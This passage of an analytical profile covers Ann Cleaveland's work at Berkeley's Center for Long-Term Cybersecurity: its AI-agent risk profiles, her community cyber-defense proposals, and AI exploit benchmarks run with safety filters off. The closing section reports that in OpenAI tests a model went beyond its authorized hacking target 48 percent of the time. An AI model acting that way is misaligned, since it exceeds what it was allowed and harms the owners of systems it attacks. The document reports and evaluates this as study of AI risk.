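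Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) called the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agent risks. But it doubted that the profile's controls would hold against the behavior the profile describes, and recommended its writer's own catalogue of controls instead. There is little evidence of adoption so far. One minor sign of interest is that *Measuring agentic AI risk*, by the compliance company Speeki, recommends the profile to businesses as detailed guidance for NIST's Measure function.

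The influence of both profiles also depends on the standing of the NIST framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, with more than 200 suggested actions, and has since been revising the main framework. Colorado's original AI law would have let companies cite the framework as part of a legal defense, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. NIST's revision is probably the Berkeley group's best opportunity to spread its guidance on agents, because guidance that NIST adopts would reach many companies that have never heard of the center.

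### Cleaveland's part in the AI program

Newman wrote the Taxonomy, and Cleaveland did not co-write the profiles. She was also not on the announced program for the agents profile's launch on February 11, 2026. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* lists a presentation by Raman and a panel with Jackson and three outside experts, moderated by Madkour, then a senior researcher at the initiative. By August 2026, the Substack profile *Nada Madkour* listed Madkour as director, the post Newman had held.

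An executive director can do a lot for such a program, even without writing any of it, by raising money, approving appointments and deciding what gets the center's attention. Cleaveland's duties included partnerships and large gifts, so she may well have helped fund the AI program. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity thanked the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, for their support in 2022, and both were also listed as donors for 2023. But the annual reports link few gifts to projects, and it isn't clear from them who paid for the profiles. The Future of Life Institute's support could also have come through Newman, who at one point worked there as an AI policy specialist while a research fellow at Berkeley, according to *Jessica Cussins Newman*, an author's note from the Swiss think tank foraus.

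The initiative grew from a program led by a research fellow into one with several standards specialists, largely while Cleaveland managed the center. Several of the specialists had loose ties to the campus. Barrett was a visiting scholar, and Madkour, Raman and Jackson were non-resident fellows when the agents profile came out. Such arrangements need contracts, budgets and approval, which would normally involve the executive director's office. However, no available source describes Cleaveland choosing these people or deciding that the program should focus on standards.

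It is even harder to give Cleaveland the intellectual credit. In 2024, UC Berkeley sought a Research Director to guide the AI program's research, which suggests that the center did not consider this her responsibility alone. Her best-documented collaboration with the AI program's leadership is her 2020 work with Newman on risk communication, which was not specifically about AI.

UC Berkeley's April 2026 advertisement for a Deputy Director mentioned programs in "cyber and AI security", but most of the duties concerned cybersecurity. The deputy would develop research on public interest cybersecurity, lead projects with state governments and industry associations, and advise the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics and the Cyber Resilience Corps. Candidates needed expert knowledge of state and local cybersecurity and a record of raising money, but they didn't need experience with AI.

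The university was offering up to $195,000 a year for a senior manager to work mainly on community cyber defense, at a time when AI attracted far more public attention. The center had added AI without giving up the clinics and local governments it was already trying to help. One job posting is weak evidence of a center's priorities, though, since employers advertise for the skills they lack and the AI program already had leaders.

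## Cleaveland's own arguments on AI and cyber defense

In an opinion article for Tech Policy Press on June 5, 2026, Cleaveland brought together the center's two main interests, advanced AI and community cyber defense. Her *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) is short, but it is the best available guide to her own thinking about AI because she is its only author.

Cleaveland starts from a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known software flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Such results had led to predictions of a "bugmageddon", in which attackers use these models to break into systems faster than defenders can repair them. Large banks, software companies and the federal government were already racing to fix their flaws. A food bank, a volunteer fire department or a rural water utility often has nobody to do that work, so she expects the least prepared organizations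 to suffer most.

She then argues that free software and free AI credits won't be enough, because the problem is "more about humans than it is about technology". An organization that keeps postponing its software updates is unlikely to find the time to train and run an AI agent to defend itself. It needs someone to help, and Cleaveland makes four proposals for supplying that help:

- expand volunteering through university clinics, state volunteer corps and companies;
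- fund shared hubs that protect many organizations at below-market cost, with early access to the AI companies' defensive models;
- build regional networks that link volunteers, hubs and government services into lasting support;
- spread enough knowledge of security within communities that organizations understand their own part in it.

A rural water utility might begin with a team of students, who would list its weaknesses and write a security plan. The students would leave at the end of the semester, but a hub could monitor the utility's network all year, and the regional network would put the two in touch. Someone on the utility's staff would still have to know enough to act on an alert. Arizona, Texas and Oregon already have regional security centers that help public agencies for free, and an Indiana program has reached schools, libraries and town governments in most of the state's counties.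 Cleaveland mainly wants more programs like these. The name Project Kaleidoscope, after the word for a swarm of butterflies, plays on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos.

### What the exploit figures measure

The figures of 157 and 120 come from a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExploitGym*. Researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave them access to models and helped run some of the experiments. The benchmark's 898 flaws are real and come from ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system and the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

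The benchmark covers one stage of an attack, turning a flaw in a program into control of the machine. The model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which may only crash the program. It has two hours and one attempt to take control. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret value that it could reach only by running code without permission. A separate AI judge checks that the model used the flaw it was given.

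The test conditions favored the models in some ways. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters and standard software defenses, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory so that an attacker can't tell where anything is. When they later repeated the successful attacks with the defenses on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Cleaveland's comment that GPT-5.5 was "not far behind" is less accurate for properly defended software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also rates Mythos Preview as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. With OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit in any of the tests.

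In other ways the totals are too low. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value 226 times and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, but Wang and colleagues didn't count cases in which a model got in through a flaw other than the one assigned, even though that flaw would be just as useful to a criminal. When they gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept succeeding at new tasks well past the two-hour mark.

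Cleaveland uses the figure of 157 out of 898 to show a trend, and later results support her on that. The figure is not the chance that a model can break into a particular school or clinic, because the benchmark leaves out Windows, which a dentist's office probably uses, and deceptive emails, which need no software flaw.

By the end of 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42.4 percent for that model on the same benchmark, compared with 17.5 percent for Mythos Preview in the original experiment. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that OpenAI released to selected customers in November, reached 48.5 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Part of the rise comes from changes in the test. OpenAI lifted the time limit for GPT-6 Astra. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude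 Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* also gives OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 as almost 26 percent, nearly twice what Wang and colleagues found. A safer comparison is between models that OpenAI tested in the same way, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 40 percent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A British government test is closer to what Cleaveland fears. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists important limits: the safety filters were off, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no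 security team was watching the network.

That last limit matters a great deal for a bank but less for a food bank, which has no security team either. The price also matters, because small organizations have had some protection from having little worth stealing while a skilled attacker's time is expensive. If a break-in costs $50, many more of them become worth attacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

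### Does human help work, and can it reach enough people?

Cleaveland's main evidence for hands-on help is a study by the Cyber Readiness Institute. She writes that water utilities with a human coach were three times more likely to complete a security program than those working alone. She doesn't give the number of utilities or the completion rates, so the increase could be from 3 to 9 percent or from 30 to 90 percent. She also doesn't explain how the utilities got their coaches. If they asked for coaches, the coached group probably included the more motivated utilities, some of which would have finished anyway.

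A utility can also complete a program and still suffer a break-in. The finding is evidence for Cleaveland's narrower point that busy organizations leave free help unused unless someone guides them through it, but it is much weaker evidence that coaching prevents attacks.

Reach is probably the bigger difficulty. Cleaveland writes of "millions of cyber-poor community organizations", but the groups she wants to expand have deployed thousands of volunteers, and the clinics served roughly 900 organizations in five years. Ten times as many clinics would still leave most of the millions unserved. The hubs look more promising, since one team can watch many networks. Cleaveland doesn't estimate the cost of any of her proposals, so it is hard to say how funders should divide their money among them.

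Some small organizations may also need less help than she suggests. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that small businesses are moving their data to cloud servers, where they can expect the same protection as large corporations. A charity that keeps its email and files with a big provider gets many security fixes automatically, so volunteers would probably do more good at a water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment, which doesn't get those fixes.

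Cleaveland has a stake in some of the programs she recommends. She lists the Consortium she chairs first among the members of the Cyber Resilience Corps, which her center helps run. Her author note discloses her role as chair. Her work gives her direct knowledge of what small organizations struggle with, but her claim that these programs are "what really works on the ground" needs evidence from people who don't run them. She also recommends several programs outside her network, including the regional centers, which could well compete with clinics for the same grants.

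Cleaveland may not be the only source of the four proposals. She calls her list a roadmap, and the center also has a "Roadmap to Community Cyber Defense", which its program director Sarah Powazek discussed on the Cybersecurity Defenders Podcast.

### Helpers, automated defense and better software

Two longer publications from mid-2026 emphasize software and automation more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, which makes no formal recommendations, explains why attackers are likely to benefit from AI first. AI can greatly speed up finding a flaw, writing an exploit or deceiving an employee. It is harder to speed up the work of defenders, who have to confirm that an alert is real, coordinate several teams and install a fix without breaking a system that people depend on.

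This supports Cleaveland, because small organizations need people for much of the slow work. But the National Academies panel also warns that organizations without AI-enabled defenses will face more automated attacks than human defenders can handle. Eventually, it expects AI to search for flaws, patch them and respond to intrusions continuously. Defenders could then gain a lasting advantage, since they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can.

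CSIS wants faster action. It calls for organizations to strengthen their defenses within months by using advanced models to find their own flaws and experts to fix them, and then to have AI systems monitor constantly. It concedes that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. It also asks Congress to fund work in sectors with little money, including small businesses and local utilities. It thinks utilities will probably need "high-end technical expertise" because old industrial equipment often requires custom repairs. This supports the case for human help, though students may not be the right people to provide it. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the CSIS report, and Google has also funded many of the clinics.

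Cleaveland accepts that defenders will rely on AI, and she wants the shared hubs to get early access to defensive models. That part of her plan looks practical. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a program that gives approved defenders access to models for finding flaws and checking repairs. A food bank would probably struggle to apply for this access and use it well, but a hub could do both for hundreds of organizations. Her disagreement with CSIS is therefore mostly about who will operate the tools, which CSIS discusses in much less detail.

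She also wants "connective tissue" between local programs, which resembles the "coordination layer" that the National Academies panel thinks could give organizations a kind of herd immunity. The panel mainly has in mind sharing threat information, while Cleaveland wants to connect people and services, but a regional network could do both.

The article offers less on software quality. None of the four proposals would require or pay software makers to sell safer products. Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies publication, argues that security will keep getting less attention than new features unless companies have a reason to care about it.

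One of Cleaveland's examples illustrates the gap. In May 2026, attackers used a flaw in Canvas, software that schools use to run their courses, to steal email addresses, enrollment records and private messages. They disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. Cleaveland doesn't claim they used AI. Most schools use Canvas as an online service run by its maker, so they couldn't have repaired it themselves. Volunteers could have helped a school warn its students and recover, but only the maker could fix the flaw for everyone.

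### Other questions about AI

The World Economic Forum's author page for Cleaveland also lists a 2026 article on the security of humanoid robots.

Cleaveland does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, or on the risk of people losing control of them. *Project Kaleidoscope* mentions neither, and the attackers in it are criminal gangs and hostile states. An AI agent can also attack a system without being told to. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Cleaveland's view of loss of control can't be inferred from her silence or from the center's profile for AI agents.
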